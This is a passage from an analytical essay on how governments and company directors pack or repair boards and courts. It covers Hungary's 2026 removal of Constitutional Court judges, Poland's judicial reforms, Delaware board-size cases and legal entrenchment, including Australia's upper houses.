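| Hungary's judges | 2012 | November 2012 | A judge's job or a year's salary, and senior posts only if vacant |
| Jóri | December 2011 | April 2014 | An apology and compensation |
| Baka | January 2012 | June 2016 | €70,000 |
| Lorenzo and Ormaetxea | October 2013 | January 2017 | Seats on the merged regulator and back pay |
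| Poland's Supreme Court judges | July 2018 | October 2018, interim order | Their posts |
| Grzęda | March 2018 | March 2022 | €30,000 |
| Pająk and three others | 2017–2019 | October 2023 | Compensation |

The sums are too small to deter a government that badly wants control of an institution. Only the Spanish regulators and Poland's Supreme Court judges clearly got back what they had lost. In Spain, a national court could annul the dismissals, and the merged regulator had several seats, so reinstatement didn't require removing a sole successor. In Poland, the Court of Justice acted within weeks, before the government had finished replacing the judges. These cases suggest that a right to finish a term protects officeholders much more if a court can suspend the removal until it has ruled.

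## Can a packed body be repaired without packing it again?

European courts protect fixed terms mostly without asking how the holder got the seat, so their rulings can also protect people whom a government installed by packing. If a new government leaves those people in place, the packing lasts until their terms end. If it removes them, it does what it used to condemn and gives the next majority a method to copy. Restoring the old selection rules is enough only if nobody has taken a seat under the new ones, as with Israel's repeal bill.

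Hungary has faced this choice since April 12, 2026, when Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, ended sixteen years of Fidesz rule and won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. All fifteen Constitutional Court judges had taken their seats under Viktor Orbán, the Fidesz prime minister. Eleven were chosen with only his alliance's votes, and the other four also received votes from part of the opposition. On election night Magyar told eight office-holders to resign by May 31, including President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court's president, Péter Polt. None did, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group.

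### What Hungary changed

In June the 16th Amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which rules out Orbán. The 17th Amendment went much further. The government published the draft on June 22 and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on July 13 by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, according to a photo caption in Šaravanja's *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke* (2026). Sulyok signed it the same week, although it ended his term, as Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reported.

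| Rule for the Constitutional Court | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | None | 70, including for sitting judges |
| Term | 12 years | 9 years for new judges |
| The Court's president | Parliament chose | The judges choose, for 3 years |
| Former members of parliament | Could serve | Lose the seat if they can no longer stand for parliament |
| Budget and tax laws | Review on a few grounds only | Full review |
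| Nominating committee | Parties have votes in proportion to their seats | No change |

The age limit removed four judges, including Polt. They left on September 1 (Kovács, 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). Some accounts count five because Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz minister, had already left on July 19 (Windisch, 2026, *Nagy mozgás jön az Alkotmánybíróságon, pár hónapra új elnökhelyettest választottak*). The amendment bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, and Hende served there from 2002 to 2025.

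On July 27, parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to Hende's seat by 138 votes to 6 (ta3, *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu. Nominanta Tiszy zvolili poslanci, Fidesz hlasovanie bojkotoval*, 2026). Critics compared the hurried procedure to Orbán's methods (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). On September 15, parliament elected five more Tisza nominees by 137 votes to 6 (Molnár, *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét*, 2026). Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally refused to vote. Four of the five replaced the judges over 70. The fifth presumably has the seat of Ágnes Czine, whose ordinary twelve-year term ended on November 15.

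Tisza has therefore chosen six of the fifteen judges, whereas ordinary vacancies would have given it one. Four more terms, which began in late 2016, end in late 2028. Filling those seats should bring its total to ten before the election due in 2030, compared with about five if it had waited.

Tisza could have used the same amendment to bring back the old nominating committee, which would have given other parties a say in filling the seats. Instead it kept Fidesz's version and chose all six judges alone. Fidesz might have boycotted a fairer committee too, but then it would have given up its say by choice.

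Other parts of the amendment suggest better intentions. It lets the court fully review budget and tax laws, which limits Magyar's own government. It also lets the judges elect their president, and the nine older judges outnumber Tisza's six. The vote was due in November, and Sereg (2026), in *Ligeti Miklós, Szabó Marcel vagy más?*, named Marcel Szabó and Miklós Ligeti, one of Tisza's new judges, as possible candidates.

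Tisza also removed some of Fidesz's locks without dismissing anyone. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the Fiscal Council lost its veto over the budget, and parliament can now change laws on taxes, public finances and state assets by a simple majority. A future Fidesz government would benefit from this as much as Tisza does. Taking away a captured body's veto is often a cleaner repair than replacing its members, although a government can use the same method to disable a body that is doing its job.

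The limit on members of parliament is the hardest part to defend. It will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, while Tisza is too new to lose many. Gizińska reports that critics know of no similar rule in any other EU country. Apart from removing Hende, the limit does nothing to repair captured institutions.

### Why the Constitutional Court didn't stop it

In June, before the government had published a draft, Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an office-holder's term. Seven judges asked to step aside because of conflicts of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda.

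In August, with Polt still presiding, the Court rejected challenges to both amendments in four decisions. It held that it could check only whether parliament had followed the right procedure, not an amendment's content. That limit comes from the Fourth Amendment, which Orbán's alliance passed in 2013 to protect its own changes. Tímea Drinóczi, a constitutional lawyer writing in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), points out that the same rule now protects the alliance's opponents.

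Polt, who was about to lose his seat, dissented. He argued that the Court should first ask whether the new clauses were constitutional rules at all. The Court had used similar reasoning against Fidesz in 2012, when it annulled provisions that parliament had simply declared to be part of the constitution. Several judges in the majority also disliked the amendments but thought they had no power to review them. One of these judges, Ildikó Marosi Hörcherné, compared the speed of the two amendments with the way Fidesz had amended the constitution in 2011.

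Drinóczi objects that these judges equate dismantling an illiberal system with building one. She is right that the aims differ, but Marosi Hörcherné's complaint is about speed, and a rushed amendment gets too little scrutiny no matter who writes it.

The decisions also mean that no Hungarian court will protect constitutional judges from a two-thirds majority that follows the right procedure. Every Hungarian election since 2010 has produced such a majority. Any proposal for repairing the Court should therefore be judged partly by how Fidesz, or anyone else, could use it later.

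### Whom should a repair remove?

| Proposal | Judges who would leave | How a later majority could use it |
|---|---|---|
| End the terms of judges whom one party chose alone | 11 | To remove Tisza's six judges |
| Pass a one-off clause naming the offices | Whoever is on the list | To write its own list |
| Apply a general rule, such as an age limit | 5, with the rules Hungary chose | To pick a limit that catches its opponents |
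| End every term and let judges reapply | Up to 15 | To choose a whole new court |
| Use only the existing dismissal procedures | Probably none | Hardly at all, but the packing lasts |

The first proposal comes from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). The Committee argues that all eleven judges owe their seats to rules that Fidesz rewrote alone, so it makes little sense to single out the four over 70. How the judges were chosen is an objective criterion, and nobody has to decide which of them ruled badly. The Committee adds that judges who lose their seats must be free to seek nomination again, and that the current opposition must get a real say in choosing the new ones. Three of its lawyers, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), made the same case in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* after parliament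 passed the amendment.

This would be the most convincing repair if both conditions were met, because the government would give up control of the seats it emptied. Tisza could have chosen eleven judges at once without the second condition, which would make this the most dangerous repair. The criterion also applies regardless of how judges behaved, so a decade earlier it would have removed even István Stumpf, who often sided against the alliance that chose him. Tisza's six new judges are now single-party nominees too, so a later Fidesz majority could use the Committee's argument against them.

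The philosopher János Kis proposed a constitutional clause that would list the offices whose holders must leave office, suspend the usual rules on their terms, and lapse once parliament had used it. The Committee's earlier paper describes his plan as free of bad faith because it doesn't hide its target behind a general rule or a sham reorganization. Kis denies that it is retroactive punishment. In his view, the conditions under which these people took office have changed so much that protecting their terms no longer makes sense.

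Parliament used a clause of this kind only for Sulyok. Nóra Chronowski defended it in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), two months before Tisza put her on the Constitutional Court. She argued that real tailor-made legislation is disguised as a general rule, whereas this clause's purpose was explicit and parliament could still elect Sulyok again. By her definition, though, the rule that removed Hende looks tailor-made. It may have had some justification, since Fidesz had changed the eligibility rules in 2024 to let him join the Court, but naming him in the clause would have been more honest.

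Whether a removal is proportionate depends on the reasons for it, even when it is done openly. The draft's official explanation for removing Sulyok was a "serious loss of public trust", with no account of what he had done. A later majority can always make the same claim about somebody else. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee accepted that parliament could remove him this way but asked for specific reasons, partly because they would make the clause harder to copy.

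Kis's case against Sulyok also leaves Sulyok no way to keep the job. After Sulyok promised to cooperate with the new government, Kis replied that a president willing to sign whatever any government sends lacks the integrity for the office. That may be true of Sulyok, but a president who refused to sign would have lost the job for obstruction.

General rules look fairer, and this one has a precedent, since an age limit of 70 applied until the alliance abolished it in 2013. Sonnevend argued in May, before Tisza nominated him, that such limits are common in Western Europe and that applying this one to sitting judges wouldn't be packing. Its effect was also modest, since ten of the fifteen judges stayed.

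But everyone knew that Magyar wanted Polt out, and Polt was 70. Human Rights Watch compared the plan to the 2011 law that forced Hungary's ordinary judges out at 62. The comparison is a little unfair, since that law lowered a long-standing age limit, while this plan restored one that Fidesz had abolished. But it fits the timing, because the four judges had about seven weeks' notice and no transition. A later majority could also abolish the limit again or choose another age that suited it.

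European law might still allow this, because constitutional judges seem to have weaker protection than ordinary ones. In *Gyulumyan and Others v. Armenia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when a constitutional amendment ended constitutional judges' terms. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, it mattered that the reform aimed to strengthen the constitutional court's independence rather than to remove particular judges. Hungary would have trouble showing that it had the same aim in removing Polt.

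András Baka, who lost the presidency of Hungary's Supreme Court in the alliance's reorganization, suggested ending every constitutional judge's term. Judges who met new criteria could compete for the seats again. Half of the new court, chosen by lot, would serve only half a term, which would stagger later appointments and, in the long run, stop one parliament from filling every seat. The first round of appointments would still depend on who nominates the judges.

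Fidesz called the 17th Amendment "constitutional revenge". Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) reports that in October Fidesz gave a visiting Venice Commission delegation a legal analysis objecting to the early removal of Sulyok and five judges. Fidesz isn't well placed to complain, but independent critics made similar points. Human Rights Watch objected that the plan lacked due process, though it agreed that the government had good reason for a major overhaul.

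The critics would instead use existing procedures, but these depend on the Constitutional Court, which decides whether to remove the country's president and whether to dismiss its own judges. Gábor Halmai therefore proposed a one-time exception that would let parliament decide on dismissals. This would at least require a case against each person, but parliament would be judging people whose seats it wanted to fill. Having an independent body review its decisions would help. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that serious, deliberate abuse can justify dismissing a constitutional judge, but only after an individual procedure with clear rules.

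### The Venice Commission's conditions

In December 2025 the Venice Commission included guidance on restoring the rule of law in its updated Rule of Law Checklist. As the Hungarian Helsinki Committee summarizes it, a reforming government, like any other, should normally respect judges' tenure and legal certainty. It may depart from them only if it has a compelling need and uses proportionate means. Relevant factors include how serious the damage was, how long it lasted and how much public trust it destroyed. The process should be open, with published reasons and a proper parliamentary debate.

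The Commission's March 2026 opinion on Polish judges adds that protection from dismissal is a means of preserving the rule of law and can be overridden when the two conflict. However, a long and blameless period in office may legitimize even an irregular appointment. The Committee concludes from this guidance that the method of choosing successors must also protect their independence.

Hungary has a strong case that repair was needed after sixteen years of one-party appointments, but its process was much weaker. The Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight days of consultation. The government allowed five, and the Committee asked it to extend the period only until July 3. The Commission also wants repairs made quickly, so some haste was reasonable, but another six days would hardly have delayed them. The number of judges removed from the Constitutional Court looks fairly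 proportionate. The selection of the new judges fails the Committee's condition because the party that emptied the seats also filled them alone.

A Commission opinion on Poland from December 2024 seems to weigh against replacing the whole Hungarian Court. Poland had considered replacing its entire Constitutional Tribunal, although twelve of the fifteen members had been regularly appointed. The Commission warned that such a replacement would put constitutional judges at risk of losing their seats whenever a majority was large enough to amend the constitution. The American scholar Kim Lane Scheppele sharply criticized the Commission's position as excessive respect for legality.

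The Hungarian Helsinki Committee replies that Hungary is different because Fidesz changed the selection rules before using them, whereas Poland's twelve judges took office under the old rules. This difference supports removing more judges in Hungary than in Poland, but it doesn't address the Commission's worry about what later majorities would do. That worry is more pressing in Hungary because two-thirds majorities are so common there.

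The Commission hasn't yet judged Hungary's removals, though Sulyok asked for its opinion in June. It first treated the request as urgent, then postponed it to October and later to its session of December 11–12, as Sereg reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026). By then Sulyok will have been out of office for almost five months. An opinion issued after the successors have taken office can do little except guide later repairs.

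### Poland's slower route

In 2023 Poland's new government, which lacked the votes to amend the constitution, started its repairs with the judicial council that the previous government had captured. Its bill would end the terms of the fifteen members parliament had chosen and let judges elect their successors. In June 2024 the Venice Commission accepted this, even though parliament would be removing sitting members, because the aim was to restore the council's independence. The old members would stay until the new ones were ready, so the council would keep working throughout.

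This is close to an ideal repair, since the government would let people it doesn't control choose the members. The principle is harder to apply to the judges the captured council had nominated. The Commission advised in October 2024 that removing all of them automatically would be disproportionate and that each needed some individual assessment. The government then drafted a law that sorted them into three groups.

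| Group | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Junior judges at the start of their careers, such as former trainees and court assistants | They stay |
| People who were already judges and won a transfer or promotion | They return to their earlier post |
| People who first became judges through the captured council, from outside the judiciary | They lose their judgeship but may work as court secretaries |

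In its March 2026 opinion, the Commission broadly approved this draft and recommended that judges in the third group keep their posts until a competition had produced a successor. Under the draft, judges could challenge their assignment to a group but not its consequences.

The grouping is more proportionate than anything Hungary did, because the consequences depend on what each person gained from the captured council. Trainees had no other way into the profession, so taking away their careers would punish them for somebody else's reform. The method would also be harder to abuse, because a later majority would first have to show that the selection body was unlawful, as European courts had already found in Poland's case.

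The reforms were carefully drafted but haven't taken effect. A Polish president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the Sejm, which the governing coalition doesn't have. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the EU released funds based on the government's promises, but the president's resistance then kept the reforms from going ahead as planned. Delay weakens the case for repair, because judges who do their jobs well for years gain a stronger claim to stay, and more people come to rely on their rulings.

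Hungary's government feared the same obstruction because it also needs new laws to unlock EU money. This was probably its best practical reason for removing President Sulyok first. Poland's experience shows the fear was realistic, although Tisza's two-thirds majority gave it ways around a hostile president that Poland's coalition lacked.

### Will the new constitution fix the selection rules?

Tisza describes the 17th Amendment as temporary. The government has promised a new constitution that won't exclude the other side. According to Fazekas and colleagues, work was due to begin in September 2026 under a parliamentary committee, take a year or more and end in a referendum. The government has since asked the Venice Commission for advice on the process. Sereg reports that this advice will be part of the opinion due in December.

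The Hungarian Helsinki Committee suggests several ways to choose constitutional judges under fairer rules. Parties could have equal votes on the nominating committee, or law schools, the Academy of Sciences and the judiciary could nominate some of the candidates. Parliament could then elect judges by four-fifths, with the threshold dropping to two-thirds after two failed rounds. Lowering the threshold would repeat the mistake in Poland's 2017 council law, because a party with two-thirds of the seats could wait out the first two rounds. An outside selector would be a better fallback than a lower threshold.

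Four of the Constitutional Court's fifteen seats are due to become vacant in late 2028. If fairer nomination rules are in force by then, Tisza will have chosen only six of the judges on its own; otherwise, it can choose ten.

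## What stops company directors from changing the size of a board to keep control?

When company directors change the size of their own board, Delaware's courts check how they did it, why they did it and how it affects the shareholders' vote. This review goes further than that of Hungary's Constitutional Court, which decided that it could check only how parliament had passed the amendments that removed several of its judges. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Disputes over their boards go to the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, and on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

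### Who sets the number of seats

A Delaware company's rules are set out in its charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, and its bylaws, which rank below the charter. Shareholders can amend the charter only if the directors propose the change first, but they can amend the bylaws without the directors' consent. Directors can also amend the bylaws if the charter lets them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the bylaws set the number of directors or how that number is chosen, unless the charter fixes the number, in which case only a charter amendment can change it.

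The directors in office can usually fill new seats themselves, under a section of the code that Counsel Stack reproduces. On a staggered board, the people they appoint serve until the next election for their group of seats.

A company can divide its directors into up to three classes and elect one class each year. Shareholders can then normally dismiss directors only for cause. An outsider who wants control of a nine-member board with three equal classes therefore has to win two annual elections. But if only the bylaws fix the board's size, a majority of shareholders might add ten seats and fill them all at once. Fixing the number in the charter prevents this, because the directors would have to propose the amendment and would refuse. It also stops the directors from adding seats on their own. Some companies instead let only the directors fill new seats, which keeps outsiders from packing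 the board but leaves the directors free to do it.

### Eight seats against two

Atlas Corporation, a mining company, had a staggered board of seven directors and a charter that allowed up to fifteen. In 1987 Blasius Industries, an investment firm, bought about 9% of its shares. Blasius wanted Atlas to sell assets, borrow heavily and pay the proceeds to shareholders. On December 30 it began asking shareholders to approve, in writing and without a meeting, expanding the board to fifteen and electing eight people Blasius had chosen, just enough to outvote the seven directors in office.

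The directors held an emergency telephone meeting the next day, raised the board to nine and appointed two people they trusted. The charter capped the board at fifteen seats, so Blasius could then win at most six of them.

In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation* (1988), Chancellor William Allen set the two appointments aside. He accepted that both appointees were well qualified and that Atlas's chief executive had approached one of them about a seat more than a year earlier. But the directors' lawyer had advised them not to wait for their regular meeting on January 6, because a judge might order them not to add seats. Allen concluded that they had acted mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority.

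Allen also found that the directors had acted in good faith. They reasonably feared that Blasius's plan would do the company great harm, and a week later their bankers reported that it could end in bankruptcy. Courts normally defer to directors who make a careful, honest business decision. Allen refused to defer here because the dispute was about who should choose the board. Shareholders elect directors to act as their agents, and an agent, however honest, can't decide how much power the principal has. The Atlas directors also had time to explain the dangers of the plan to the shareholders and let them decide.

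Allen still allowed a board to interfere with a vote if it had a compelling justification. His example was a bidder about to get a bare majority of the shares at an unfairly low price just as the board finds a better offer. He also thought a court would be very unlikely to overturn an enlargement of the board that the directors had made for reasons unrelated to the vote.

Blasius won this point, and the ruling protected the shareholders' right to choose. But Blasius lost the fight for control because its plan fell just short of support from a majority of the shares.

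### Legal but unfair

Allen was building on *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). Chris-Craft's directors faced a difficult election, so they brought the annual meeting forward and moved it to a more remote place, leaving their opponents less time to campaign. They argued that neither Delaware law nor the company's bylaws forbade this. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed but restored the original date, because "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". A judge therefore checks first whether directors had the legal power to act, and then whether they used it fairly. *Coster v. UIP* (2024), a Vanderbilt Law Review article, uses the phrase "twice-tested" for this.

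In *MM Companies v. Liquid Audio* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a board enlargement even though it didn't decide who had a majority. Liquid Audio had five directors in staggered classes, and a hostile shareholder, MM, looked likely to win the two seats up for election. The directors raised the board to seven and filled the new seats. Two seats of five wouldn't have given MM control, but if two of the other directors had resigned, it could have had two votes of three. On a board of seven, that would have taken four resignations. The ruling means that directors can't pack a board just to weaken a minority.

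Directors have also tried removing seats. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), a staggered board facing a challenge cut the number of seats up for election from three to one, which guaranteed that the existing directors would keep their majority. The Delaware Court of Chancery blocked the cut. According to an early ruling by the same court, the directors of Ionic Digital, a Bitcoin mining company, reduced their board from six seats to five in February 2025, about two weeks after recognizing that a shareholder meant to run candidates against them. This would have left only one seat up for election. McCarter & English's *Shrinking Board Causes Sizable Tension* reports that the directors said a smaller board would cost less and an odd number would avoid ties. These reasons are sensible in general but don't explain the timing, and the court found that the directors had breached their duties. It ordered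 them to reopen nominations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Celsius' Spinoff Ionic Told to Reopen Board Nominations* (2025), even though they had been right to reject the shareholders' first nominations as defective.

Directors can also try to keep control by raising the vote needed to change the company's rules. In *Chesapeake v. Shore* (2000), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a supermajority requirement for bylaw amendments because the directors had adopted it during a fight over their own seats.

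### When shareholders cut terms short

Shareholders have to follow the rules too. In 2010 the gas company Air Products was trying to take over a rival, Airgas, which had nine directors in three staggered classes. Air Products won three seats at Airgas's September annual meeting, and shareholders approved its proposed bylaw to hold the next annual meeting in January, only four months later. Winning three more seats then would have given it six of the nine.

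In *Airgas v. Air Products*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a bylaw that shareholders had adopted to move up the company's annual meeting. The charter gave directors terms that were meant to last three years, and the early meeting would have cut one class's terms by about eight months. In effect, this would have removed those directors without the 67% vote that the charter required. The shareholders' motives didn't matter, because a bylaw can't override the charter.

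However, a charter amendment can end directors' terms early. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), the Court of Chancery ruled that shareholders could abolish a staggered board and then dismiss a director before his term was up. Unlike the European regulators who won their cases, directors have no right to finish a term if the company validly changes the rules.

### The present test

Directors nearly always lost once a judge applied Allen's requirement of a "compelling justification", so judges who thought the directors had behaved reasonably tended to find that blocking the vote hadn't been the directors' main purpose. In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), Chief Justice Collins Seitz combined the earlier rules with the test for takeover defenses. The combined test applies when directors interfere with the election of directors or with a shareholder vote in a fight for control, and the directors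 have to prove their case.

1. They must show a real threat to an important interest of the company. Thinking that they know better than the shareholders who should run it doesn't count.
2. Their motives must be proper, not selfish or disloyal.
3. Their response must be reasonable and go no further than the threat requires.
4. It must not take away the shareholders' vote or pressure them to vote a particular way.

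Directors can change who votes for the board, which can be as effective as changing the board itself. UIP, a property services company in Washington, had two equal owners, Steven Schwat and Marion Coster, who had inherited her husband's half. When they couldn't agree on directors, Coster asked the court to appoint a custodian with full control of the company. The board, which sided with Schwat, then sold a one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, a senior employee and director, for about $41,000. The sale cut Coster's share from half to a third and ended the deadlock.

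The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale. Appointing a custodian with such broad powers could have let investors cancel contracts that UIP depended on. The company had for years promised Bonnell shares, and he could side with Coster in future votes. The third step is the weak point. Coster argued that the directors could have opposed her request for a custodian, and Seitz answered that they didn't have to take that risk. But a court could have refused her request, or appointed a custodian only to break ties, and her vote would not have been diluted. So the test is easier to pass than Allen's was, at least for a small company in an unusual crisis.

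Courts still restrain directors in more ordinary contests. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Board's Rejection of Activist Nomination* reports that the court found it disproportionate for the board of Empery, a company with Bitcoin holdings, to reject a rival's nominees outright. As in *Blasius*, the directors could have put their concerns to the shareholders.

### Agreements that control the seats

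A founder can also control a board by contract. Ken Moelis made such an agreement with his investment bank in 2014, the day before its shares began trading. He had 96.8% of the votes at the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). By 2024 he had less than half, but the agreement still required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of decision and to help keep people he chose in a majority of the seats.

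A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that the consent requirements and several of the rules on board seats were invalid. Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing a company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, and the terms of this agreement were in neither.

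| Term of the agreement | 2024 ruling |
|---|---|
| The board can't have more than eleven seats | Invalid |
| Moelis names candidates for a majority of the seats | Allowed |
| The board must nominate them | Allowed |
| The board must recommend them to shareholders | Invalid |
| The company must make reasonable efforts to get them elected | Allowed |
| If one of them leaves, the board must appoint another of his choice | Invalid |
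| Every committee must include his candidates in proportion | Invalid |

Moelis argued that companies routinely sign contracts that limit their boards, such as loans that restrict dividends. Laster replied that this agreement had no commercial deal behind it and existed only to settle who governed the company. He noted that Moelis could have put most of the same terms in its charter.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the section lets companies make such agreements with shareholders if the charter could lawfully contain the same terms. It applies to existing agreements but not to lawsuits already pending. *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, calls the changes significant and controversial.

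In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling without deciding whether the terms broke the law. The charter could have contained these terms, so they were at worst "voidable", meaning they remained in effect until someone successfully challenged them. The pension fund had waited too long to challenge them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026).

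The case for section 122(18) is that investors can read these agreements before they buy shares. The danger is that a veto over board size, which prevents packing, can also help minority owners keep control long after they have sold most of their shares. The founders of Goosehead Insurance and their early partners could choose the nominees for a majority of the board, and veto any change in its size, as long as they kept 10% of the shares. In 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the price of its public shares fell by more than 21% in a day. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026), Laster approved a settlement that lets the board act without the founders' consent, or decline to support their nominees, when its legal duties require it. The settlement also ended the founders' veto over hiring and firing senior officers, but kept their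 veto over changes in the board's size.

### What carries over to public bodies

Delaware's cases show that judges can review the purpose and effect of a change in a board's size even when nobody disputes the directors' power to make it. Judges often infer the purpose from the timing and the other options available. Under a similar test, Utah's legislature would have had to prove in 2026 that the state's supreme court had a real backlog and that two more justices would help. The legislature would probably have struggled, since the judiciary hadn't asked for them.

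A test like this would also fill a gap in European law, which doesn't cover a government that adds seats without ending anyone's term. In Delaware, shareholders can sue when directors add seats, because the directors have weakened the shareholders' vote.

The rulings rest on directors' duty to use their powers loyally for the company and its shareholders, which courts can enforce. But legislators owe voters no comparable legal duty, and some American courts have doubted that they can examine legislators' motives at all, as in the case of the state detective whose office disappeared for three days. To strike down a packing law, a judge would usually need a constitutional rule, such as the one protecting the governor's powers in North Carolina.

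A legislature that packs a commission resembles Blasius more than the Atlas directors. Allen objected to the directors' two seats but not to the shareholders' plan to add eight, because the board ultimately answered to the shareholders. A legislature can similarly argue that a commission it created answers to it. Legislators are more like the directors when they act to frustrate an election, as North Carolina's outgoing legislature arguably did in 2024 when it took control of the elections board away from a newly elected governor. The case for protecting voters is stronger than the case for protecting shareholders, because shareholders can sell their shares more easily than citizens can leave a state, but the law protects voters less.

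Public bodies also lack a court like Delaware's, which hears these disputes often and can decide them before the next election. Ionic's directors reduced the size of their board on February 6, 2025, and the court ruled against them on May 21. The dispute over North Carolina's elections board has lasted almost two years, and the new members have been in office for most of that time.

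## Which legal locks on a body's size and selection rules have held?

A company can fix its board's size in its charter, but most public bodies depend on an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal by simple majority. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary law. The locks that have survived a serious test also applied to their own repeal and required the consent of someone the governing majority didn't control.

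### Can one legislature bind the next?

Suppose Congress creates a seven-member commission and requires a two-thirds vote of each house to change its size. A later Congress could probably repeal that requirement and add seats by simple majority, because American courts follow the principle that one legislature can't bind its successors.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued that courts should abandon the principle that a legislature can't bind its successors. They noted that the Constitution doesn't state it, and that legislatures already limit their successors by borrowing money, signing long contracts and confirming judges for life. They didn't think the risk of misuse justified the principle, because legislatures can misuse the power to pass ordinary laws too.

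John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport had already made the main objection in 1995, in a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). They argued that a law later legislators can't repeal works like a constitutional amendment, and the Constitution allows amendments only through its own, much harder procedure. Roberts and Chemerinsky also defended the traditional rule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003).

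The critics seem right about boards. If a simple majority could entrench its laws, a party about to lose an election could use 51% of the votes to pack a commission and require 67% to undo it. Debts and contracts are different because a later legislature can still change course by paying to do so.

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that this debate covers only part of the problem. Besides making laws formally harder to repeal, politicians can pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who votes, or hand decisions to judges, agencies or international bodies that will outlast them. Levinson and Sachs find it hard to justify policing formal entrenchment while leaving these substitutes alone. Packing a board with long-serving allies is one such substitute. Groups that would fight to keep a board can also protect it informally,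 but Wisconsin's board of former judges lacked that protection.

The table compares five bodies whose formal protection ranged from almost none to a treaty.

| Body | Lock | Who must agree to a change | Has anyone tested it? | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland's upper house | Almost none | Both houses and the British government | Yes, and the house was abolished in 1922 | Packing |
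| New South Wales's upper house | Double entrenchment | Both houses and a majority of voters | Yes, it held in 1932 and 1961 | Packing, until a 1933 reform fixed the number of members |
| Germany's Constitutional Court | Constitutional text | Two-thirds of both houses | Not yet | Lowering the vote needed to elect judges |
| India's Supreme Court | Unamendable principle | In effect, the judges | Yes, it held in 2015 | Delaying appointments |
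| European Central Bank | Treaty | All 27 EU countries | Only its protection against dismissal | Choosing friendly national governors, or pressing members to resign |

### Two Australian upper houses

New South Wales and Queensland began self-government with an elected lower house and an appointed upper house, the Legislative Council. The governor appointed the council's members for life, and no law limited their number. Both colonies required special majorities for some changes to the make-up of parliament, but not for repealing those requirements. Loveland recounts in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment* (2023) that New South Wales repealed its clauses by simple majority in 1857, after two years. Queensland did the same in two steps, in 1871 and 1908.

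Queensland's Labor party wanted to abolish the Council because it blocked Labor's bills. Another law of 1908 let the government hold a referendum on a bill the Council had twice refused to pass. Labor tried this in 1917, but 61% of voters rejected abolition, so it turned to packing the Council. Sixteen new Labor members weren't enough for a majority, according to Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Legislative Council*, and the governor refused to appoint more. When he retired, senior Labor politician William Lennon stood in for him and on February 19, 1920 appointed another fourteen, whom local newspapers called the "Suicide Squad". Both houses had passed the abolition bill by November 3, 1921, and the act took effect the following March, according to Founding Docs' *Constitution Act Amendment Act 1922 (Qld)*.

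The referendum law couldn't prevent this, because it gave the government another way to pass bills and didn't require a referendum before abolition. An outside veto also offers little protection if its holder doesn't want to use it. The British government could have refused its consent, but Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, treated the matter as Queensland's own business.

In New South Wales, the Labor premier Jack Lang tried the same method in 1926, but several of his party's Council members deserted him in the decisive vote. His conservative successor, Thomas Bavin, added section 7A to the state constitution in 1929. The Privy Council's *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) reproduces the text. A bill to abolish the Council or change its powers couldn't go to the governor for assent until a majority of voters had approved it. The same applied to any bill repealing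 or amending section 7A itself, an arrangement called double entrenchment.

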